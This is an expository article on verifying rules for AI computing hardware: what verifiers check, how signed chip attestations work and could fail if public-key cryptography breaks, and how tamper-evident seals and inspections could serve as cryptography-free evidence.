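# AI compute governance mechanisms that use no cryptography

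## What rules on AI computing ask a verifier to check

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power. A rule about compute might cap the calculation that goes into a single AI model, require companies to register their chips, or keep chips out of certain countries. Each rule needs a way to check that chip owners obey it. Many proposals use cryptography for this. Chips send reports about themselves, and secret keys protect those reports from forgery. Other proposals use physical means, such as seals, limits on wiring, electricity meters and inspectors who count chips on site.

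Regulators are interested in hardware because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists five properties that make compute easier to regulate. Developers of the most capable models need it, large amounts of it are hard to conceal, owners can withhold chips from others, inspectors can measure it, and few firms make it. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

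### Chips, servers, pods and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, so the field often calls them GPUs. Nvidia's H100 chip is a common unit for measuring the size of a group of chips. Manufacturers mount several chips, often eight, in a server. Operators stack servers in racks and house the racks in a data centre, which also holds the power supply and cooling the chips need. The links that carry data between chips are called the interconnect. They are fastest inside a server or rack, slower across the building and slowest between sites. A pod is a group of chips with fast links to one another and slow or no links to the outside.

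Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and that a hundred of them fit in a 12-metre container. Frontier developers may train a model on more than 100,000, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

### Training and inference

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. Chips run the model on some examples, measure the error in its output, and calculate how a small change to each weight would affect that error. The list of these effects is called the gradient. The chips use it to adjust all the weights slightly, then move on to the next examples. A training run repeats this step a great many times, usually across many chips. Inference is the use of the finished model.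 The weights stay fixed while the chips turn inputs, such as a user's question, into outputs.

Copies of a model in training must exchange updates, as an example with a single weight shows. The model multiplies its input by the weight *w*, which starts at 1, and each of two chips holds a copy. Chip A gets the input 1, with a right output of 3, and chip B gets the input 2, with a right output of 4. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient is (output − right output) × input, which is (1 − 3) × 1 = −2 on chip A and (2 − 4) × 2 = −4 on chip B. The chips exchange these gradients and both use the average, −3. Subtracting a tenth of the average from *w* gives 1.3 on each chip, so the next step starts from identical copies that reflect both examples. Without the exchange, *w* would have moved to 1.2 on chip A and 1.4 on chip B, and after many steps there would be two different models,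 each trained on half the data.

When the model is opened to customers, *w* stays fixed at 1.3. One customer sends a 2 to chip A and gets back 2.6. Another sends a 5 to chip B and gets back 6.5. Neither answer depends on the other chip, so someone could cut the cable between them without any customer noticing. In a real model, the gradient is about as long as the list of weights, which can contain many billions of numbers, while a question and its answer are often no more than a few pages of text.

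This contrast holds only between copies of a model. When a model is too large for one chip, developers split it across several, and those chips exchange intermediate results constantly in both training and inference. Training copies also need not exchange updates at every step, since low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let groups of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges. O'Gara and colleagues expect that progress in such decentralised training would weaken limits on cluster size and checks on what a cluster is computing more than it would weaken checks on where chips are.

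### Operators and verifiers

The operator is the party that owns or runs the chips and may want to hide what they do. The verifier is the party that checks whether the operator keeps a rule, such as a national regulator, a foreign government or an international inspectorate. Some computer scientists call the operator the "prover", as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) does. If two states signed a treaty, each would be both an operator and a verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. This definition does not require certainty, and how much confidence a verifier needs depends on whom it is checking.

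A cooperative company under domestic law is easier to check than a hostile state. The regulator can demand the company's records, question its staff, send an auditor and impose a fine. A hostile state can refuse entry, instruct its staff to lie, take chips apart in its own laboratories and build replacement parts that look like the originals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Roughly, these are an owner with little reason to cheat, one that would cheat if it could escape notice, and one that would cheat openly. A hostile state that operates its own data centres is a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chips, and the report warns that the security features on today's commercial chips are not typically designed to stop such an attacker.

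The openness needed to show compliance might also expose a state's military or intelligence work on the same chips, which makes a government reluctant to admit inspectors even when it is keeping the rules. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume this and several other difficulties, and conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed much more about mechanisms inside the hardware, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. No pair of states has tried these schemes, so all of these estimates are judgements.

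No international inspection regime for AI chips exists as of December 2026. The usual model for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check states' declared nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, rates physical inspection of data centres as labour-intensive but deployable now. Governments have so far agreed on much less. China and the United States decided in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A dialogue in Shenzhen is also due to cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi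 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). None of these reports describes a right for one country's inspectors to enter another's data centres.

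### The governance goals

Proposals for rules on AI computing differ a good deal in what they would permit, but they draw on a fairly short list of things for a verifier to establish or bring about:

- Counting and locating chips at declared sites. If an operator declares 20,000 chips in a building, the verifier wants to know that all 20,000 are there and that they stay there.
- Confirming that chips are off. Some proposals would have operators power down any hardware whose use the verifier cannot check.
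- Ruling out a large training run. The chips may work, for example on inference, but must not jointly train a large model.
- Capping training compute. Training is legal up to a fixed amount of calculation, and the verifier has to show that the total stays below it.
- Finding undeclared sites, meaning data centres or stores of chips that the operator has kept off the list.
- Establishing which model was run or tested, so that an operator cannot submit a harmless model for a safety test and put a different one to work.
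- Locating chips remotely, without a visit.
- Licensing or disabling chips remotely, so that a chip stops working when its owner loses permission to use it.

Export controls are a major reason for the last two goals. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling of AI chips and calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing the American controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a November 2026 rule expands those controls by restricting sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries.

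Caps on training use a unit called the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare specify a number. The strictest prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others set the cap at 10²⁷. A verifier enforcing the lower cap has to watch much smaller sites. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate in training, would take about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a thousand such chips would reach the lower cap in 29 days. Reaching the higher cap would take 100,000 chips more than nine months.

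One way to enforce a cap is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and both then assess whether the unexplained remainder is enough for a violation. A thousand chips supply 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm that 650,000 of those hours went to permitted work, the remaining 70,000 would allow about 10²³ FLOP at the rate above. That is a tenth of the lower cap, so ten such months in a row would be enough to reach it. The calculation would be wrong if the operator had another thousand chips in a warehouse, so enforcing a cap also requires a sound count of chips and some assurance that no hidden site exists.

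### How a chip reports on itself with a key

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys, which are very long numbers. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check these signatures but cannot feasibly produce them.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much work a certain chip did in June. At the factory, a security module inside the chip generates a key pair. The private key stays in the module, and the manufacturer gives the regulator the public key and the chip's serial number. Through June, a meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity. On 1 July the regulator sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The module puts the serial number, the count and the random number into a short report, signs it with the private key, and sends the signed report back. The regulator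 checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the count. If the operator sends a copy of May's report, the signature is still valid, but the report doesn't contain the random number the regulator sent on 1 July.

A signed statement of this sort is called an attestation, and it can identify a model as well as describe activity. Many designs rely on a trusted execution environment, a closed-off part of a processor whose contents even the chip's owner should be unable to read or change. This environment can compute and sign a hash of a model's weights, which is a short string that changes if the weights change at all. The verifier can then compare two hashes to check whether the model that passed a safety test is the one now answering customers, without seeing the weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, calls this feasible in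 the near term because cloud companies already have the hardware. Their public AI services do not yet offer it.

The same signature helps to locate a chip. A server in a known place sends the challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the area. Congestion and indirect routes make the estimate less precise. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

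Under a licensing scheme, the regulator signs a permit for one chip, and the chip checks it with the regulator's public key before it will work. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the permit expires after a set amount of computation and the owner must apply for another. They also discuss chips that verify one another's identities before exchanging data, which would let a regulator limit how many chips can join one training run.

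Two of the goals fit this pattern badly. A chip unknown to the verifier sends it no reports, so signatures cannot reveal an undeclared site. A chip without power cannot sign a statement that it is off, and the verifier cannot tell it from a chip whose network cable is unplugged. A separate power meter could sign a reading of zero, but the verifier would then have to trust the meter and its key.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact report. For remote location, Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem. An operator who extracts it from the chip can put it in a small device next to the regulator's server, ship the chip to another continent, and have the device answer every challenge on time. The operator could also use the key to sign a made-up count of clock cycles. A large enough quantum computer could get the key without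 physical extraction, by calculating it from the public key in the signature schemes now in common use. The regulator's own key is even more valuable to an attacker, because whoever holds it can issue a licence to every chip that accepts it.

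## How public-key cryptography could fail, and what it means not to need it

An operator that cannot extract a private key from its chip can bribe someone at the factory, steal a backup or try to calculate the key from the matching public key. The public key contains all the information needed, so the scheme is safe only because the calculation would take too long.

### Shor's algorithm

Most signatures today use either RSA or elliptic curves. An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. For example, suppose the primes are 3 and 11, which are far too small for real use. The public key is 33 and an exponent, which here is also 3. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If the hash of a chip's June report is 5, the chip signs it by raising 5 to the seventh power, dividing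 by 33 and keeping the remainder, 14. To check the signature, the regulator raises 14 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash.

An operator who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, use that to find the private key, 7, and then sign any report. RSA-2048, a common key size, uses a 617-digit product, which no published method for ordinary computers could factor in a useful time.

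In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for quantum computers that turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 33, for example, an attacker could start with 5 and repeatedly multiply by 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The results are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then 5 again. The number halfway through this ten-step cycle is 23, and 23² leaves a remainder of 1. So 23² − 1, which equals 22 × 24, is a multiple of 33. The number 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares the factor 3. Some starting numbers don't reveal the factors, and the attacker then tries another.

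The hard part is finding the length of the cycle, which for a 617-digit number can itself have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can hold a huge number of exponents in superposition and calculate the remainders for all of them in one pass. Reading the result at that point would give only one remainder, at random. So the machine first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes outcomes that don't fit the cycle cancel out. A few readings then reveal the length, and an ordinary computer uses it to calculate the number's factors.

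The same method also breaks elliptic-curve signatures. The private key is a whole number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q* found by adding a fixed point *G* to itself *k* times. The sum *aG* + *bQ* stays the same when *a* rises by *k* and *b* falls by 1. This is also a repeating pattern, and finding the size of the repeat reveals *k*.

### Hashes and shared secret keys

A good hash function has no such pattern, and neither does a good cipher that uses one secret key shared by two parties. A device and a verifier can use a shared key in place of a signature. The device computes a short tag from its report and the key, and the verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the two tags match.

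The best general quantum attack on a shared key is Grover's algorithm, which searches *N* possibilities in roughly √*N* steps. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about 10²² years, and using a hundred machines would make it only ten times faster. Researchers also look for mathematical shortcuts. In July 2026 Anthropic reported one against AES, the standard cipher for shared keys, but it worked only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and it needed 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

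Shared keys have a drawback for treaties. Anyone who can check an authentication tag can also make one, so a tag that convinces the verifier is not proof to a third country, which can't rule out that the verifier made it.

### The size of the quantum computer

Qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, make frequent errors, and most of a code-breaking machine would consist of spare qubits for correcting them. Estimates of the machine's size therefore depend heavily on assumptions about errors. *Alice & Bob* (Ivezic, 2026) reports an October estimate from the French company of that name that 22,593 "cat qubits" could break RSA-2048 in three days. A cat qubit stores its value in a microwave field in a way that makes accidental flips between 0 and 1 very rare. That leaves mainly one other type of error to correct, so the machine needs far fewer spares. Alice & Bob builds cat qubits, and its estimate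 holds only if it can make tens of thousands of them work together as well as the calculation assumes.

Estimates for more conventional qubits are higher. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take just under a million qubits and less than a week, assuming one error per thousand operations and an error-correction cycle every microsecond. Google later published an estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Marcel Tiepelt found this estimate to be of the same magnitude as the one for RSA, and noted that the RSA paper gives the details of its calculation, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a mailing-list thread hosted by NIST, the American standards body.

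No machine of this kind exists. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) still describes code-breaking quantum computers as a technology of the future. IBM's 2023 Condor chip had 1,121 qubits, a twentieth of Alice & Bob's figure, and they were not cat qubits.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Public-key cryptography may be at risk even before quantum computers can break it. On 2 December 2026 American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic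 and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company has named the algorithms or published its methods.

Outsiders have tried to infer the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, because the NSA told operators to look for them but still accepts RSA and larger curves as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentions no leap in quantum hardware. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the same larger sizes.

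Hurst's objection explains the NSA's list, but not what browser makers did next. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Chrome will stop trusting P-256, the usual 256-bit curve, in the certificates of authorities that vouch for websites, but will keep trusting RSA-2048 there. That makes a problem with elliptic curves more likely. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

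Officials say criminals are unlikely to exploit the discovery, and Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects it to remain "the domain of national security" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Compute governance could still be at risk, because the operator who wants to forge a report may be a state.

### The attack on lattice problems

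The main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are ML-DSA, which signs, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret key. *A gentle introduction to lattice-based cryptography* (Menezes, 2026) explains that both depend on the difficulty of lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The private key is roughly a list of small numbers, and the public key is a set of equations about them that are all slightly wrong. If the private numbers are 2 and 3, a correct equation would be 3*x* + 5*y* = 21, but the public key might give 22 instead. Two exact equations with two unknowns are easy to solve, but with hundreds of unknowns and a small error in every equation, all known methods are too slow to be practical.

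The standards build these equations from patterned blocks to keep public keys short. Each block has a size *n*, called the ring degree, and the number of blocks is the rank, *k*. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the work of unreleased Claude models. One contains a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. For a fixed *k*, its running time grows as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, whereas cryptographers had expected exponential growth, which is much faster once *n* is large.

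An example with invented constants shows why this matters in theory but not yet in practice. Suppose an older attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 8,192 the new attack is far faster, taking 2²⁷⁰⁴ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. But at *n* = 256, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use, it takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps against 2¹²⁸. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives 1,024 as the largest degree in any of NIST's lattice schemes, which is still much too small for the new attack to be faster. The two standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks of the same size, which makes the new attack even slower.

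Anthropic had shared drafts two weeks earlier with outside cryptographers, who gave their verdict in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The group recommends going ahead with the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer would break existing systems. It also recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly.

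The group expects the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reach real key sizes. However, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers strengthened confidence in lattices without the pattern, a slower alternative.

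### Three cases

How much a break would damage compute governance depends on when it happened and how far it reached. Suppose first that all monitored chips have switched to ML-DSA before anyone can forge the older signatures. New reports are then safe. An old report is still good evidence to a verifier who received it at the time and stored it securely, since nobody could have forged it then. It is weaker evidence in a dispute, because the operator can say that the verifier forged it later with the broken key. A report that turns up late, with an old date and an old signature, has no value as evidence. Anyone who recorded encrypted traffic from the monitored sites can also read it after the break, which might expose military or commercial work that the operator wanted to protect.

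The damage is greater if the break comes while chips with unchangeable keys are still running. Software can switch to a new algorithm, but a key or signature check built into the silicon may be impossible to change after manufacture. Garrett gives the example of the TPM, a small security chip in many ordinary computers that stores the machine's identity key. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. An AI chip with similar limits would keep sending signed reports after the break, but the operator could forge indistinguishable ones. With the manufacturer's key, the operator might also sign altered firmware, the chip's built-in software, that makes a genuine chip miscount its activity.

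Garrett thinks that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars, and that hardware with a weak key may therefore be no less secure than before if breaking the key costs more than extracting it. Inspections change this comparison, because extraction requires taking the chip to a laboratory and may leave marks on it, while calculating the private key requires only the public key and leaves the chip untouched. A verifier could demand new chips or add newer security hardware to the old ones, but until then it would have to rely on other evidence.

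In the remaining case, lattice schemes fail along with RSA and elliptic curves. No known attack comes close to breaking ML-DSA, though in July Anthropic reported an attack on the design of HAWK, another lattice signature scheme, which was then still a candidate for standardisation. NIST's backup standard, HQC, uses different mathematics, but it only helps parties agree on secret keys and cannot sign. Chips could still sign with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that depends on hashes alone, provided that they could switch to hash-based signatures in time. In the simplest hash-based scheme, a chip publishes the hashes of two secret numbers, and later reveals one number to sign "yes" or the other to sign "no". To forge the answer without stealing the numbers, an attacker would have to reverse the hash.

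### Public-key-free and cryptography-free evidence

Evidence is *public-key-free* if it would still convince the verifier when the operator holds every private key, including those of the chip, the manufacturer and the verifier itself. It may use secret keys that a device shares with the verifier, as well as hashes. Evidence is *cryptography-free* if it relies on no key or hash at any step, from the measurement to the verifier's decision. All cryptography-free evidence is therefore also public-key-free.

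This test is stricter than any of the three cases requires. A hash-based signature fails it, even though the mathematics may be sound, because an operator with the private key can sign anything. With so strict a test, the verifier doesn't have to predict which algorithm will break, or whether a key will be computed, stolen or handed over by a compliant manufacturer. Evidence can pass the test and still be weak, as with a seal that is easy to copy.

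If public-key cryptography fails, a shared key remains secure only if it reached the device safely. If the device and the verifier agreed on the key over a network using public-key methods, an operator that recorded the exchange and holds the private keys can recover the shared key. Having an inspector load the key by hand avoids this. The operator must also be unable to read the key from the device afterwards.

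Even a wax seal can depend on public-key cryptography. An inspector presses a stamp into wax across a cabinet door, photographs the seal, and compares it with the photograph on the next visit. This check uses no cryptography if the inspector carries the photograph on paper. But if the inspector downloads it on site from an office server, public-key cryptography normally protects the connection. An operator with the server's private key could then break the seal, replace it with a rough copy, and send the inspector a photograph of the copy.

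Whether checking a chip's serial number requires cryptography depends on how the number is read. An inspector can compare the number engraved on the chip with a paper list without using cryptography, though an engraving is easy to fake and proves little about what is inside. If the chip reports its number over a network, the verifier believes the report only because it is digitally signed, so the check depends on public-key cryptography. Without the signature, anyone could send the number.

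A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns an input, the challenge, into a response that depends on tiny manufacturing variations, so two chips of the same design give different responses. Before the chip goes to the operator, the verifier records its responses to thousands of random challenges. Later, the verifier sends one of these challenges over the network, compares the response with the recorded one and never uses that challenge again. This involves no private key, so the evidence is public-key-free as long as the list stays secret and the operator can't learn to predict the responses. It is not cryptography-free, because the list serves as a shared secret key. A correct response also shows only that the chip is reachable over the network, since the operator can forward the challenge to another building. Other designs use the circuit to generate a private key that signs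 reports, so they still depend on public-key cryptography.

When a camera sends an encrypted feed, the verifier cares less about secrecy than about knowing that the pictures come from that camera and show the room now. If the camera proves its identity with a private key, an operator that has the key can send last week's recording, or an invented one, as the camera's own. If an inspector installed a shared key by hand instead, the feed would not depend on public-key cryptography unless the camera also accepted software updates signed by the manufacturer. An operator with the manufacturer's private key could then install software that replaces the pictures before the camera encrypts them. A camera that used no cryptography would have no network connection and accept no updates. It would record onto film or a memory card inside a sealed box, and an inspector would collect the recording and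 check the seal.

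## Tamper-evident seals and enclosures

A seal shows whether someone has opened a door, a box or a connection, but unlike a lock, it doesn't keep people out. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, count a seal as defeated when someone reaches what it protects without leaving any trace that the usual inspection would find. Tearing a seal off doesn't defeat it, because the next inspector will see that it is missing.

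Seals are tamper-evident, which means that interfering with them leaves a trace. A tamper-resistant device, such as a welded steel case, makes interference slow or difficult. A tamper-responding device detects interference and reacts, for instance by erasing its memory or destroying a chip. A steel case with a seal on the door and a self-erasing memory inside would be all three.

Someone can get into a sealed cabinet without breaking the seal by cutting a hole in the back. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has more experience with seals than any other inspectorate, treats the container, the wire and the seal as one system and inspects all three. A 2011 IAEA handbook describes a laser scanner that maps the cracks, pits and dents in a container's surface. Comparing a later scan with the first would reveal where someone had cut the metal and welded it shut.

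### The life of a seal

The agency's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap about the size of a coin. It snaps onto a metal base and traps the two ends of a wire. The inside surface of each cap has a random pattern of scratches and solder smears that a forger cannot easily copy. The agency keeps a photograph of this surface as a reference.

The inspector passes the wire through the fastening of the door or lid, brings both ends into the seal and snaps the cap shut. At the next visit, perhaps years later, the inspector checks the container and the wire, then cuts the wire and removes the seal. The old seal can't be reused, so the inspector fits a new one, which has its own picture on file. The inspector takes the old seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the inside of the cap with the reference picture. Johnston and Garcia add that users should take care over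 how they buy, store and dispose of seals. Unused seals left in an unlocked cupboard would make it easier for someone to replace a seal on a container.

The drawback is that nobody knows the result until the seal reaches Vienna. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes a replacement made of aluminium and polycarbonate. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it. On the next visit, the inspector photographs it again using a reader with a special lens and compares the pictures on the spot. The agency planned to use this seal more widely from 2023 and eventually to retire the metal caps.

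### Eyes, images and keys

Other seals use light, such as the COBRA seal, which has a plastic cable of optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so when an inspector shines a light into the cable, the fibre ends show a pattern unique to that seal. A camera records the pattern at installation and again at each check. The IAEA uses about 2,000 COBRA seals a year. It was still buying fibre-based seals in 2026, according to a tender notice in Defence Online's *Fibre Based Optical Seals*.

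The agency's electronic seal, EOSS, sends a laser pulse around a loop of fibre about eight times a second. If someone opens the loop, the seal logs the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. In 2011 the agency knew of no way to splice the fibre between two pulses. Inspectors can read the log remotely, and they rely on secret keys inside the seal to confirm the log is genuine. The seal erases these keys if it detects someone opening its case.

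| Seal | What the inspector checks | Does the check need a key? |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder inside the cap, against a photograph | No |
| Field-verifiable seal | Etched patterns, against three photographs | No, unless the photographs travel over a network |
| COBRA | Pattern of fibre ends and reflective particles, against an image | No |
| Ultrasonic bolt, for use under water | Echoes from randomly placed metal discs, against a recording | No |
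| Adhesive seal, for a day at most | Deformation of the material, by eye | No |
| EOSS | Log of openings, through a reader or remotely | Yes |

The metal cap therefore uses no cryptography if the reference picture is kept on paper, like the photograph of the wax seal. The field-verifiable seal, as the agency uses it, does not meet this condition because its reader sends photographs to headquarters.

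### What seals would protect in a data centre

A seal on a server's lid would show whether anyone had removed a chip, added a network card or attached a probe. Sealed plugs in unused ports would reveal new connections, and a fibre loop through a cable's connectors would reveal whether anyone had unplugged the cable. The verifier's equipment needs seals too. The IAEA seals its cameras, and a verifier could also seal a power meter and the clamps that attach it to the supply.

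Some schemes already assume protection of this kind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that records all traffic in and out of a data centre. The scheme works only if data has no other path out of the building, and the paper leaves the physical monitoring to others. Seals on ports and cables would provide part of that monitoring, but they would not reveal a hidden radio transmitter or a cable that inspectors had never found.

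Stored chips are the easiest case because they resemble the nuclear material for which the IAEA designed its seals. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open their cabinet between inspections. A seal could also hold a circuit breaker in the "off" position. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the verifier confirms continuously that powered-down hardware stays off. The verifier could check a passive seal only during inspections, but could monitor an electronic one continuously.

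Servers in use are harder to keep sealed, because technicians have to open them for repairs. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers of eight, and technicians open one server in 20 each year. They would break 125 seals a year, or about one every three days. Sweden's planned repository for nuclear waste faces a similar problem, because its casks would need to be sealed and unsealed almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) concludes that sending inspectors for every seal would overburden the IAEA, and explores seals that the operator's staff could handle. The IAEA already lets operators attach its electronic seal, as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it.

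Checking the seals also takes a lot of work. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, with a core group of about 275 inspectors. Checking 2,500 lids monthly would require 30,000 checks a year at this one site. Sealing the doors of racks that hold four servers each would reduce the number to 7,500, but every repair would then expose four servers instead of one.

A seal is useful only if it was applied to the right object, and an ordinary label doesn't prove that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with copied manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that the smugglers had already shipped to China. Before sealing a server, an inspector would therefore have to check that it works and contains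 the declared chips.

An intact seal shows that the hardware is the same as on the day of sealing, but not what the chips compute, because new software can arrive through the network cable without anyone opening the enclosure. A CSET report on checking military systems for AI makes the same point about inspections in general, which give certainty only in the very short term because the operator can change the code as soon as the inspector leaves. Seals can help to rule out a large training run only by preserving a physical condition that prevents one, such as a missing cable or a switched-off power supply.

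Inspections may also come too late. A thousand H100s could reach the strictest proposed training cap in 29 days, so an inspector who came every three months might find the broken seal long after the run had ended.

### The Los Alamos tests

Starting in the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested whether seals work. Johnston and Garcia report on 94 types of seal, most of them in wide use. The team defeated all 94, in an average of 4.3 minutes and at an average cost of $56. The quickest defeat took three seconds and the slowest about two hours. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) describes a further study of 198 seals with the same outcome.

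By 2006 the team had studied 244 types of seal in detail and defeated every one. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports a median of 43 seconds for the fastest attack on each seal, with $5 of tools and supplies. Repeating the attack on another seal of the same design cost a median of nine cents. The team usually needed 12 minutes to think of a successful attack, though learning to carry it out well often took much longer.

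The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar delayed an attacker by only 0.3 seconds more on average. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, and simple methods also defeated seals for nuclear use. According to Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, makers and users tend to greatly overestimate how hard their own seals are to defeat.

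The evidence that these attacks would fool an inspector is weaker than the headline result suggests. Only 7% of the 393 attacks, about 28, went through strict blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For about half, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For another third, the team had no users to ask and relied on its own judgement. The attack times are for a well-practised attacker, and the results are at least 20 years old, so they predate the IAEA's field-verifiable seal.

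Johnston also found that 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often changed how people installed and inspected the seal than the seal itself. Inspectors do better when they know the likely attacks and have practised on defeated seals. A more basic problem, in Johnston's view, is that an ordinary seal must store the evidence of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide it. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes that instead hold a piece of information meaning "not opened" and erase it at the first sign of tampering, so the attacker has no evidence to remove.

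Verification of nuclear treaties has a better record in the field than seals have in laboratory tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest verification systems for these treaties detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were only a few such attempts, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record. The systems also combined several methods, from on-site measurement to satellites, so their success doesn't show how well the seals alone performed.

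### Why many weak seals might be enough

An operator that wants to misuse sealed chips usually has to defeat more than one seal. Suppose it needs 160 chips, in 20 servers with one seal each, and that an inspector who checks a defeated seal notices the problem 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 20 seals pass is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the inspector would catch the operator 99.9% of the time. With 10 defeated seals, the chance of detection would be 97%. If the inspector had time to check only a random fifth of the seals, the chance of detecting an operator that defeated 20 would still be about 71%.

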